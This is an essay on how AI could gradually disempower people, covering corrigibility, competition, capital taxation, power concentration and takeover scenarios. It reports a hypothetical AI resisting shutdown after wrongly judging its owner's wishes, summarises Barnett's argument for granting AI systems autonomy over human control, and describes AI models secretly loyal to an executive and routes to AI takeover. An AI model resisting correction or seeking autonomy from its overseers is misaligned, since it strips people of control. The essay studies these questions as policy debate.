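Christiano wanted aligned AI systems to be *corrigible*, which means that they let people correct them and switch them off. Such systems follow people's present wishes rather than a fixed idea of what is good for people in the long run. In response to Christiano's essay, Dai argued that a corrigible system would inherit its owner's mistakes and that unaligned systems would take advantage of those mistakes.

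Suppose a family insists on keeping its money in a car factory that earns 10% a year, when data centres earn 20%. An obedient AI manager keeps the factory, while an unaligned system reinvests everything in data centres. The family's wealth then halves relative to the system's about every eight years. Dai compared the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI, who can see the opponent getting into better positions but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every move.

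Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind, such as making money for the owner while keeping the owner in control of the company and its profits. A manager with those instructions would sell the factory. Dai objected that Christiano had earlier written about systems that follow much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that he assumed narrow wishes when arguing that the systems were safe and broad ones when arguing that they could compete.

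Christiano then explained that he meant what people would want after reflection. He argued that if an owner expects rivals' investments to be more useful, a system that serves the owner well will make similar investments, even if the owner could never have found them alone.

This answers the objection about competitiveness, but it creates a problem for control. Dai pointed out that a system might wrongly conclude that its owner, after reflection, would not want to switch it off, and then resist when the owner tried. Christiano accepted that people may want to require systems to always accept correction, as a precaution. Owners who did so would sometimes bear the consequences of their own bad decisions. Going by the table of returns, they could keep this up for centuries if it lowered their returns by one percentage point a year, but not if it lowered them by ten.

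Good advice from AI would help only the people who took it. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues gave the example of Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's former president, who could have asked the world's best economists about price controls but either did not ask or did not listen. Another commenter used Christiano's reasoning about spending to argue that the loss from ignoring good advice would happen once, because the people who did listen would keep their influence.

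The loss could still be large. Suppose the people who listen own only 1% of human capital and everyone else's wealth eventually becomes negligible. Those who listen would start with 0.99% of the world's capital and the AI with 1%, so each would end up with about half of all wealth.

### Values that favour growth

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, distinguishes who does the work from whose values direct it. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children rely on the guard's labour, but that labour serves the parents' values. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work in an economy that still served human values. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive, and asks whether human values would too, even if alignment involved no trade-offs.

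Some competition hurts everyone involved. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, so both would gain from agreeing to limit them. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. He is more worried about rivals that have no reason to agree.

His main example is a system with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A system that wants to make paperclips has a reason to save resources for making them, so it might agree with people to expand more slowly and waste less. A locust-like system would refuse, and on reaching a new galaxy it might burn nearly everything there to reach the next one 1% faster. People who wanted to live in that galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying the resources they needed to live there.

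Less exotic values could give an AI system an advantage too. A system willing to lie or cause suffering has more strategies to choose from than one that refuses to. Systems that value money or growth for its own sake may do better than systems that want money for some other purpose, and competition could then make the first kind more common.

Over decades, a small advantage of this kind would change very little. If a locust-like firm on Earth started with 1% of all wealth and earned 21% a year by ruining coastlines that people wanted to keep, while everyone else earned 20%, it would need about 550 years to own half of all wealth. Carlsmith is concerned with the very long run, where even slight advantages could decide who ends up with nearly everything.

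How bad this would be depends partly on whether settlers in space can defend what they hold. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack, and estimated that doing nothing about locust-like systems would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith said he was no expert on the physics, but was surprised by how confident people were that defenders would have the advantage.

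An agreement not to race cannot work if one side wants to race, so people would have to prevent locust-like systems from being built or from growing too powerful. This could require limits on reproduction, technology or space settlement, enforced by an authority strong enough to stop anyone from breaking them. Carlsmith finds this frightening because such an authority could become tyrannical or stop all progress, but he still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control.

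### Whether owners' self-interest would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its developer or owner wanted. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI.

Commenters asked why owners would let this happen. One expected AI-run companies to keep paying most of their surplus to shareholders, who could spend it on whatever they liked, such as art. One of the paper's authors answered that he knew very little about what the companies he held shares in were doing, and that many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in their own companies. The commenter replied that companies still mostly do what benefits shareholders, which is why people buy shares.

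A defender of the paper proposed a simple model of two competing teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would win and its people would lose power.

A critic answered that if alignment is solved, requiring that people keep control puts team B at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can compete just as hard as team A's and let people decide what to do with the gains. The critic also gave an example in which alignment still needs work and team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead. If team B did no alignment work, it would win half the time. If it spends a month on alignment, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the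 time. If that work has a 50% chance of success, team B's people win and keep control in only one case in six. The critic blamed this result on unsolved alignment and on team A not caring whether its people kept control.

The two sides also disagreed about whether people would have to make sacrifices for alignment once or repeatedly. The paper's defender imagined an obedient AI offering to build a successor that would beat the competition but had a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner under pressure might accept. If the owner made the same choice ten times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 35%. The critic expected the first aligned systems to help people align later ones, so that most of the sacrifice would come early. The critic's view seems more likely to hold if owners have time to wait for a safer successor, which they would not have in a close race.

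*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* sides with the critics but makes a narrower claim. It accepts that power could become concentrated among a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but questions why the dozens of people who control the leading countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves, if their AI systems were aligned. In a later discussion, Duvenaud allowed that gradual disempowerment may be an extension of the alignment problem, because AI systems aligned with a person or an organisation would start working on the problem of disempowerment on their behalf, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others had pointed out.

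The critics' argument is persuasive for people who already control capital and understand what is at stake, but it offers little to anyone else. Even if every AI system were aligned and every owner kept the same share, people without capital would still have none.

### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Some of these disadvantages matter less because people do not have to match every strategy their rivals use. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. If an unaligned firm grew by taking risks with everyone's lives, people with 99% of the world's resources could shut it down. They could also tax savers to cancel out the advantage of an AI that reinvests everything.

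A small tax on unaligned capital might be enough to let people keep their share. If unaligned capital earned 20% a year and aligned capital 19%, a 5% tax on the income from unaligned capital would make the two grow equally fast. But if people's capital grew by only 10% a year because they spent half of their income, the tax would have to be 50%.

People would have to identify unaligned systems before they could stop them or tax them separately. This could be difficult if the systems hid their aims or operated through companies with human owners. People would also have to act together, although anyone who refused could profit by doing business with the unaligned systems.

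People would have a limited time to do this. With a one-point difference in returns, they would hold most of the capital for about 550 years. In the earlier examples of unequal saving, they would hold most of it for only 53 or 16 years. After that, the AI systems would hold the majority and might be able to stop people from doing this.

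## Whether governments could direct the surplus to people

In the years before AI systems held most of the world's capital, governments could tax it, spread its ownership or limit its growth. Premise 6 is that they do not reverse the process. Economists have proposed many ways to direct the surplus to people, and several would work in theory. It is less certain that governments would adopt and keep these policies once they no longer needed people's work.

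### Why governments would need new sources of revenue

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. This source shrinks relative to the economy if machines take over most work. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

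(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40%, wage taxes could raise at most 46% of output. All US taxes together raise about 25%. Wage taxes could not raise 25% if labour's share fell below about 29%, and at a labour share of 10% they could raise at most 9.5%. The government might still collect more dollars than today if output had grown enough, but many more people would depend on the government.

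Governments would therefore have to tax something else or acquire part of the capital. The taxes and the spending rule in the table come from Trammell and Patel, and the rest comes from Korinek and Lockwood.

| Proposal | How it works | Effect on growth | Effect on who owns capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Owners pay a part of their wealth each year, and the richest pay the highest rate | Slows it | Spreads ownership |
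| Consumption tax | Buyers pay tax on purchases, and everyone receives an equal payment | Little | Little |
| Inheritance tax | Heirs to large fortunes pay, and heirs to small ones get a subsidy | Slows it less than a capital tax | Spreads ownership once a generation |
| Minimum spending rate | Owners must spend a set part of their wealth | Slows it | Stops heavy savers from outgrowing everyone else |
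| Public or universal shares | The government or every citizen owns part of the AI companies | Little | Spreads ownership |
| Windfall clause | A company promises to share exceptional profits | Little | Little |

### Taxing what people buy

Suppose one person receives $90,000 a year from capital, a neighbour receives $10,000, and both spend all the money they get. The government puts a 100% tax on purchases, which doubles prices, and splits the revenue equally between them, so each gets $50,000. The richer person can now buy goods worth $70,000 before tax, and the neighbour can buy $30,000 worth.

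This tax does not discourage saving, because a dollar spent next year is taxed the same as a dollar spent today. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend it as the main tax for an economy in which machines do most of the work but people still do most of the spending. Trammell and Patel agree that it would cause little economic harm. But the richer person still owns nine times as much capital as the neighbour and has the influence that comes with it.

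A consumption tax also collects nothing from an owner who reinvests everything. That matters little if the owner or an heir eventually spends the money, but an AI system that kept building data centres forever would never pay. Korinek and Lockwood turn to a tax on capital for an economy in which such systems absorb most of the output.

### Taxing capital

Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest everything they keep after tax. If the government taxes that income at 50% and gives the money to people to spend, the capital grows by 10% a year instead of 20%. With a 25% tax, it grows by 15%. The higher tax brings in twice as much at first, but after 16 years the lower one brings in more each year.

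Trammell and Patel expect taxes on capital to slow growth much more than they do today once full automation lets the economy grow through saving alone. They still favour a high, progressive tax on capital because they think little else would stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice of tax rate to harvesting a growing tree. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, uses part of it for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. People live on the tax. If people value consumption next year at a fraction β of the same consumption today, the best tax rate is

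τ = 1 − β

With β at 0.96, the government takes 4% of the entity's capital each year. If that capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the tax removes about a quarter of the growth. The best rate depends heavily on how willing people are to wait. Under another common assumption about their patience, it is 11%, which removes almost two-thirds of the growth.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) asked why AI systems outside human control would let people tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not address this question because it assumes that the government can collect the tax. If people were still in control, Weinzierl would worry less than Korinek and Lockwood about capital taxes, because losing some investment would matter little in a world of abundance.

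Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as people still had jobs. Savers who want a certain return after tax will stop investing until the return before tax is high enough to provide it, and workers with fewer machines earn less. In the earlier worked example with σ at 2 and 10% depreciation, capital per worker settled at about 28, which gives a wage of 1.59. If the government takes half of the return after depreciation, savers need 6% a year before tax instead of 3%. Capital then settles at 9 and the wage at 1.12. The tax raises 0.27 per worker, so workers who received all of it would have 1.39, which is 13% less than without the tax.

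Albrecht adds that a worldwide tax would not solve this problem, because savers who have nowhere to move their money can still spend it instead of saving it. This objection is strong while wages remain a large part of income, but it weakens as wages disappear. It also assumes that owners care only about their return. Owners who accumulate capital for its own sake, as Patel thinks some of the richest people already do, might keep saving even if the government took half.

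Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption first and AI-held capital later, which would avoid much of the harm to workers. They would also tax rents, meaning profits beyond what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. A tax on land, for example, does not reduce the amount of land. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources could not raise more than the income from those resources, which is roughly 5% of world income.

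A flat tax on profits would also do little to save jobs. If replacing a worker with software adds $10,000 to a company's profit, a 30% tax still leaves the company $7,000 better off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same in a formal model, where the tax rate cancels out of each firm's decision to automate. The paper distinguishes this tax from a robot tax, which firms pay for each task they automate.

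### Inheritances and spending rules

People plan their own retirement more carefully than their heirs' inheritance. About half of what they leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, according to research that Trammell and Patel cite. A tax on large inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than a tax on living owners would. They also suggest giving every newborn a "baby bonus". But an AI system or a foundation that never dies leaves no inheritance, so an inheritance tax would miss the owners most likely to keep accumulating.

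A minimum spending rate would reach the heaviest savers, but it would have to be higher than the 5% of assets that American foundations already have to spend each year. If capital earns 20% a year, the wealth of people who spend half their income grows by 10%. Holding the heaviest savers to the same growth would mean requiring them to spend 10% of their wealth each year. Trammell and Patel point out that such a rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a limit. They also warn that owners might count investments, such as research, as spending. An AI system could meet the requirement by buying computing time to make itself more capable.

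### Giving everyone shares

If the government moved a fifth of American households' publicly traded stock into a fund that all households owned equally, the poorest half's share would rise from 1% to almost 11%, and the richest 1%'s share would fall from 54% to about 43%. Economists call this policy universal basic capital.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare giving people shares in the capital with taxing capital to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The two policies can produce the same incomes. Under the tax, however, the machines still belong to a small group of people, who have a reason to hide their wealth and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Payments from shares grow automatically with the capital. People would have to be barred from selling their shares,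 because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again.

A government could also buy shares with tax revenue. If it taxed the income from private capital in the earlier example at 25% and reinvested all the revenue at a 20% return, the economy would still grow by 20% a year. After 25 years the public fund would own about 65% of all capital. The fund would have paid people nothing by then, but they could live very well on it afterwards.

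A fund that large would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Trammell and Patel write that if equal incomes were the only aim, the state might as well own everything and let AI entrepreneurs compete inside the public sector. They want to redistribute the capital itself so that power is spread too. Payments alone may not let people direct the surplus, since recipients do not necessarily have any say in what the machines build.

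Windfall clauses require less government action because companies adopt them voluntarily. If an AI company promised to share half of any annual profit above $1 trillion and then earned $1.2 trillion in a year, it would owe $100 billion, or about $12 for each person on Earth. Such a promise is easy to sign because the company owes nothing until it is extraordinarily rich, but by then it may also be powerful enough to break the promise.

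One proposal from 2026 is "Plan A", a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Growiec and colleagues describe. In it, countries agree to cap the production of robots and computing power. Companies bid for permits to build them, and the revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they have to buy a permit before they build anything. The cap would also give governments more time to adapt, though it would slow growth. It works only if every country with the necessary factories takes part.

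Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI software, such as a charge per word generated, to become ineffective. Software is cheap to copy, so in their model nearly all income eventually goes to the scarcer chips and robots that run it. Korinek and Lockwood support such charges as a form of consumption tax when consumers pay them, but they compare taxing computing hardware today to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

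### How fast capital could leave

A country that taxes capital alone may lose it. Factories rarely move, but their owners can build the next one somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. If capital earns r a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of it after

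t = ln 1.5 / ln(1 + r)

years. That is about eight years at a return of 5%, and seven months at 100%.

Investors can withdraw capital from a country more quickly if it wears out quickly, because they can simply stop replacing it. Machines that lose 7% of their value a year have lost half of it after almost ten years. AI chips lose about 30% a year, so they lose half their value in about two years. Automated factories would also not need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel suggest that they could operate in international waters or in space, where no country would have the right to tax them.

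Companies can also avoid tax without moving any machines. They shift profits and intellectual property to low-tax countries, according to research cited in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026). One remedy is to base what each company owes on its sales inside the country, as in a share-ownership scheme that Growiec and colleagues discuss. A company would then owe the same wherever it put its data centres. This works as long as companies sell to people, but it would raise little from machines that mostly traded with other machines abroad.

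Large countries have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland's economy was small. Trammell and Patel warn that a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They hope AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope "tenuous".

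### Why governments might stop serving people

All these policies depend on a government that wants to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the army and the civil service, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. States had a reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted motivated soldiers.

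Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from ten equally large AI companies and 10% from everyone else. It would lose 9% of its revenue if one company left the country, and 10% if everyone else stopped paying tax. A minister who thinks only about the budget would worry about a single company almost as much as about all the voters.

People could normally fall back on other kinds of influence. A government that ignores a strike may face a mutiny, because soldiers have relatives among the strikers and can refuse to shoot. AI-controlled weapons would fire on strikers unless someone had designed them not to, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI would weaken citizens' influence in all these areas at about the same time. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them what a law meant and what to put in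 the next one. AI companies could also spend their growing profits lobbying for policies that would increase them further.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while states still needed millions of nurses, engineers and soldiers, these people would keep much of their influence. This is mainly an objection to premise 1, which assumes that machines become able to do nearly all work.

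Peaceful redistribution on the scale required also has little precedent. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of a state or a deadly epidemic. Britain's higher inheritance taxes, which helped to break up the peers' fortunes, came after the First World War. Governments had good reason to tax the rich more when they depended on human soldiers, and they might lose that reason if their armies were automated.

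### How a few people could take power

AI systems could also help a small group take control of the government, because a leader with millions of AI workers would need hardly anyone's consent. Until now, anyone planning a very large project has had to persuade many people to help, and some of them could refuse or talk to the press. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration* by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

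Money would buy more as well. Today a rich founder has to attract talented people, who may prefer to work for someone else. Jeff Bezos had far more money than Elon Musk and started his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Musk started SpaceX, but SpaceX pulled well ahead. If the best engineers were AI systems that anyone could rent, the richer founder could rent more of them.

80,000 Hours describes several ways to seize a government with such a workforce. A president might commission military AI systems that obey the president rather than the law. An AI company might train its models to be secretly loyal to its chief executive and then sell them to the army. Or a group with a large lead in hacking might take over weapons that others had built. Better alignment would not prevent any of these, because the systems would be following orders.

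Governments and companies could reduce the risk by training AI systems to follow the law, checking them for hidden loyalties and giving rival institutions access to equally good systems. 80,000 Hours points out that nearly everyone would benefit from such precautions, including most powerful people, who would lose out if a rival took over. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover is inevitable, but these powerful people would have to agree on the precautions while competing with each other.

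### Whether democracy could survive without workers

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. A surgeon who keeps only a fifth of each extra dollar may work less, but a robot would work just as much. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they may accept much higher taxes on it. Weinzierl adds that most countries already tax dividends and profits despite economists' objections, and he thinks these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate. Voters would have more reason to demand such taxes if the owners of AI became enormously rich.

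These arguments explain why people in a democracy would want to redistribute, but they do not show that democracy would last. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep political power through their ability to cause disruption, even if nobody needed their work. They compare this to going to the gym, which people started doing when machines took over the physical work that had kept them fit. A society could deliberately preserve enough power among ordinary people for them to "demand a say" in laws and the use of resources, though hopefully not enough for them to destroy the world. Their example of such power is the ability to engineer a virus, which AI may give many people.

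A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper replied in the comments on Trammell and Patel's essay that biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they would threaten a state less as it came to run on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have every reason to reduce the danger posed by a large free population. The commenter's extreme example was a smaller population kept as brains in vats, which would be easier to protect. Revolts would also become harder as AI systems learned to predict dissent.

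The reply is convincing about biological weapons. Even if it were wrong, a widely shared ability to cause mass death would be a terrible safeguard. If eight billion people had that ability and one in a million used it, there would be 8,000 attackers. Milder disruption is more plausible, since data centres depend on power lines and cooling water that people could cut off. But this would give people influence only while the machines remained within reach and badly defended.

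The commenter's last objection applies to every policy that voters have to approve. People's wishes change with their culture, and AI systems may come to shape that culture. Voters might then still be able to elect any government they liked, but no longer want it to redistribute anything.

### What happened in states that live on oil

Governments with large oil revenues can already fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent because their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore most other people. Oil made Equatorial Guinea, for example, one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979.

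Qatar has shared its income much more widely. Its citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care, although they have little say in how the country is run. But nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and get much less. An AI-funded state might be similarly generous to a small group and exclude everyone else, including people in other countries.

Statistical studies reach different conclusions about how much oil itself makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources.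 Given the later finding, many oil states may be undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil.

Norway is the best-known exception. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the government's oil income into a public fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government normally spends about 3% of the fund each year, close to the 4% rate in Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil, so voters and courts could decide what to do with the money.

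Two differences make Norway less reassuring as a model for AI. Oil companies pay 78% tax because they cannot move the oil fields, while AI companies could build their next data centre in another country. Norway's government also still depends on its people, most of whom work and pay taxes, and who staff the army and the police. The same is true to some extent of every oil state, even the most repressive, so none of them shows how a government would behave if it didn't need its people.

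Alaska shows that voters may not be able to protect even a popular payment. The state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and politicians have since set the amount in each year's budget instead of following the original formula. If residents had owned shares in the fund outright, they would have had a stronger legal claim to the money.

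Norway's experience suggests that people would do best to secure shares and legal rights before AI produces most of the wealth. They would have less time than Norway did. At an annual return of 20%, capital that reinvests everything doubles within a four-year term of government. At 100%, it grows sixteenfold, so the owners who fund election campaigns could be sixteen times as rich at one election as they were at the previous one.

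## Whether a smaller share of wealth would be a catastrophe

Without government redistribution, people's share of the world's wealth could keep shrinking while they lived better than they do today. People could lose their share of wealth, their standard of living, or the power to decide how the economy and the state are run, and one loss does not always bring the others. Sweden's nobles lost most of their share of private wealth but stayed far richer than the average Swede. Qatar's citizens live well but have little say in how their country is run.

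### What people could still afford

Suppose people own everything at first, but their share then falls to 1% while the world's output grows a thousandfold. Since 1% of 1,000 is 10, the average person's income is ten times what it was if the population stays the same.

Many people could be poor despite that average, because those without capital would have no wages. If people's 1% were distributed as unequally as publicly traded shares are among American households, the poorest half would get a hundredth of all human income. Each would have about a fifth of what the average person had at the start.

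Some things would also become harder to afford, above all land. If people still spent a tenth of their income on land, and AI systems spent a tenth of theirs on sites for data centres and solar panels, total spending on land would be a thousand times higher. The amount of land would be the same, so rent per acre would also be a thousand times higher. People whose income had risen tenfold could rent only a hundredth as much land as before. They might not go hungry, since machines could probably grow far more food on each acre, but few could afford a garden. Owning land would protect people from higher rents. But if land made up a tenth of all wealth, people who together held 1% of the wealth could own at most a tenth of the land, even by putting all of their wealth into it. Energy would be less of a problem as long as AI systems could keep building power stations.

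The law could change too. If AI systems held 99% of all wealth and spent 1% of it on lobbying, people would have to spend 99% of theirs to match it. A law that gave data centres first claim on farmland and electricity could do as much harm as confiscation. But AI systems that already held 99% of all wealth could gain only about 1% more by taking the rest, so even a small risk of a damaging fight might deter them. That protection would weaken if people became easier to defeat.

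People could afford ten times as much as they used to buy, except for land and other things in fixed supply. They would mainly lose the ability to stop others. People who hold most of the world's wealth can shut down a firm that takes risks with everyone's lives, but with 1% they would have to persuade the AI systems to do it, so abundance does not guarantee freedom. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could create a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom, but explores an unlikely case in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

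### Whether people lose the power that AI systems gain

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes that AI systems will become very powerful and asks whether people would lose power. The answer depends on what power means. *Power-to* is the capacity to do many different things. A researcher who cures cancer gains it by becoming rich, and patients gain it by becoming healthy. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they have agreed to it and benefit from it. Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*, and it is the only one of these kinds of power where one side's gain has to be the other side's loss.

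AI systems are likely to seek power-to, the ability to achieve goals, because money and machines help with almost any goal. They could gain this kind of power without taking anything from anyone. Bales shows that the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it also relies on a second sense of the word, in which one party's gain is another's loss. A sound argument for that conclusion needs more steps, and each of them could fail.

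| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems have goals that more resources always help them achieve | Their goals may be modest |
| People cannot make these goals compatible with human wellbeing | Alignment may work well enough |
| The systems acquire vast resources | They may not be capable or numerous enough, or people may not hand them enough power |
| They acquire or use these resources at people's expense | They may create new wealth, as the cancer researcher does |
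| They have a reason to control people | They may be so capable that they neither need human work nor fear human interference |
| Force works better than trade | People may fight back, with help from other AI systems |

An AI system would have both the ability and a reason to control people only within a limited range of capability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system could not control people, and a much stronger one might have no reason to. Premise 1 narrows this zone, because AI systems have no reason to make people work if human work has almost no value. They might still have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

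The last two steps in the table do not matter if AI systems take or buy up the resources that people need. They might do this even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to them. This possibility best fits the argument about capital, since AI systems could outbid people for land without coercing anyone.

How much people would lose depends on how many resources the AI systems' goals require. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system that must judge within a minute whether a particular trade is a good idea. Such a system has little use for most of the world's resources. If its goal were to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, it could always use more. In the worst case, people would be unable to build good lives, which Bales calls *incapacitation*. They might also have no influence over the course of civilisation, which he calls *disenfranchisement*.

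Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably and finds the arguments that they will speculative. But premise 3 gives some reason to worry even if most AI systems have modest goals. The few that always seek more could eventually hold most AI-held capital, and their goals are the most dangerous to people.

People could be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons that made Earth too dangerous to attack. People would own far less than 1% of the galaxy's resources and have no say in most of what happened there, but their lives could be as good as they are now, or better. Bales does not settle whether this counts as disempowerment,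 partly because the answer depends on whether the AI civilisation would be a good one.

### The case for sharing control with AI systems

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, argues that people could lose most of their relative wealth and influence without this being a bad outcome. He means a peaceful change in which people and AI systems keep cooperating, not one in which AI systems steal people's wealth and leave them poor, or heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive. Barnett uses Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy but finds it reassuring. Most of the new industrial wealth did not come at the landowners' expense, and many of them grew richer while their class declined.

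Barnett argues that it should not matter morally whether a mind is biological. We let children grow up, make their own choices and become powerful, so he sees no reason to deny this to an AI system with similar mental capacities. He also asks readers to imagine parents who had a child genetically engineered to serve them, and who could rewrite the child's preferences whenever these got in the way. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks AI alignment, as many researchers approach it, is strikingly similar.

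This argument depends on AI systems having interests that matter morally. Barnett expects advanced systems to have complex preferences and probably experiences too, and he leans towards thinking that the preferences alone are enough. If he is wrong, people would be giving up most of the world's wealth for nobody's benefit. He accepts that AI systems are much less predictable than children and that people should extend freedoms to them cautiously and gradually. Like Salib and Goldstein, he thinks legal rights would give AI systems a reason to stay peaceful.

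In a reply to Barnett, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that other classes gained on the aristocrats by earning wages. AI systems might not be able to do this, because anyone could make more copies of them and some copies would work for no more than the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. This is a good objection to the comparison with aristocrats, though AI systems could still get rich if they kept part of the wealth they managed. The objection does not address Barnett's moral argument.

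Barnett expects the law to protect people even after AI systems become much stronger. In a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he noted that any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet few live in constant fear of being robbed or killed. Ian Turner asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats. Turner's comparison seems to fit people and superintelligent AI better. Laws against theft and murder protect each of us partly because everyone else needs the same protection, and AI systems might need quite different laws.

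Christiano had already answered the moral argument in his 2014 essay on capital accumulation. He saw the appeal of letting machines own a large part of the future, but pointed out that this open-mindedness is a human preference, which we shouldn't expect machines to share automatically any more than we expect bacteria or corporations to. People might therefore give AI systems a share out of fairness and not be treated fairly in return. Barnett relies more on AI systems' incentives than on their goodwill, since they could pursue their goals through lawful trade without risking a war. But these incentives would weaken as people had less to trade and less ability to fight back.

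Even if Barnett is right about the moral status of AI systems, it does not follow that people should create so many of them. Bales notes that once such systems existed and outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. But people who keep control can share more of it later, whereas they may be unable to take back what they have given away.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

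The heads of AI companies publicly discussed a similar question in November 2026. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view say that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that the same reasoning might apply to preventing disasters.

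Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", which might live comfortably but do not control the household.

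Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei used the same phrase as Altman, "a terrible idea", to describe handing governance to AI. Amodei wrote that society should never give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, on which his view was "mixed". He thought more autonomy for AI would save many lives but might need limits where it threatened jobs or let AI systems build their successors with too little supervision.

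Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He did not address his own earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said, however, that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

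Handing safety-critical cases over to AI could fit Amodei's distinction, since a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, but distributing resources is much closer to governing.

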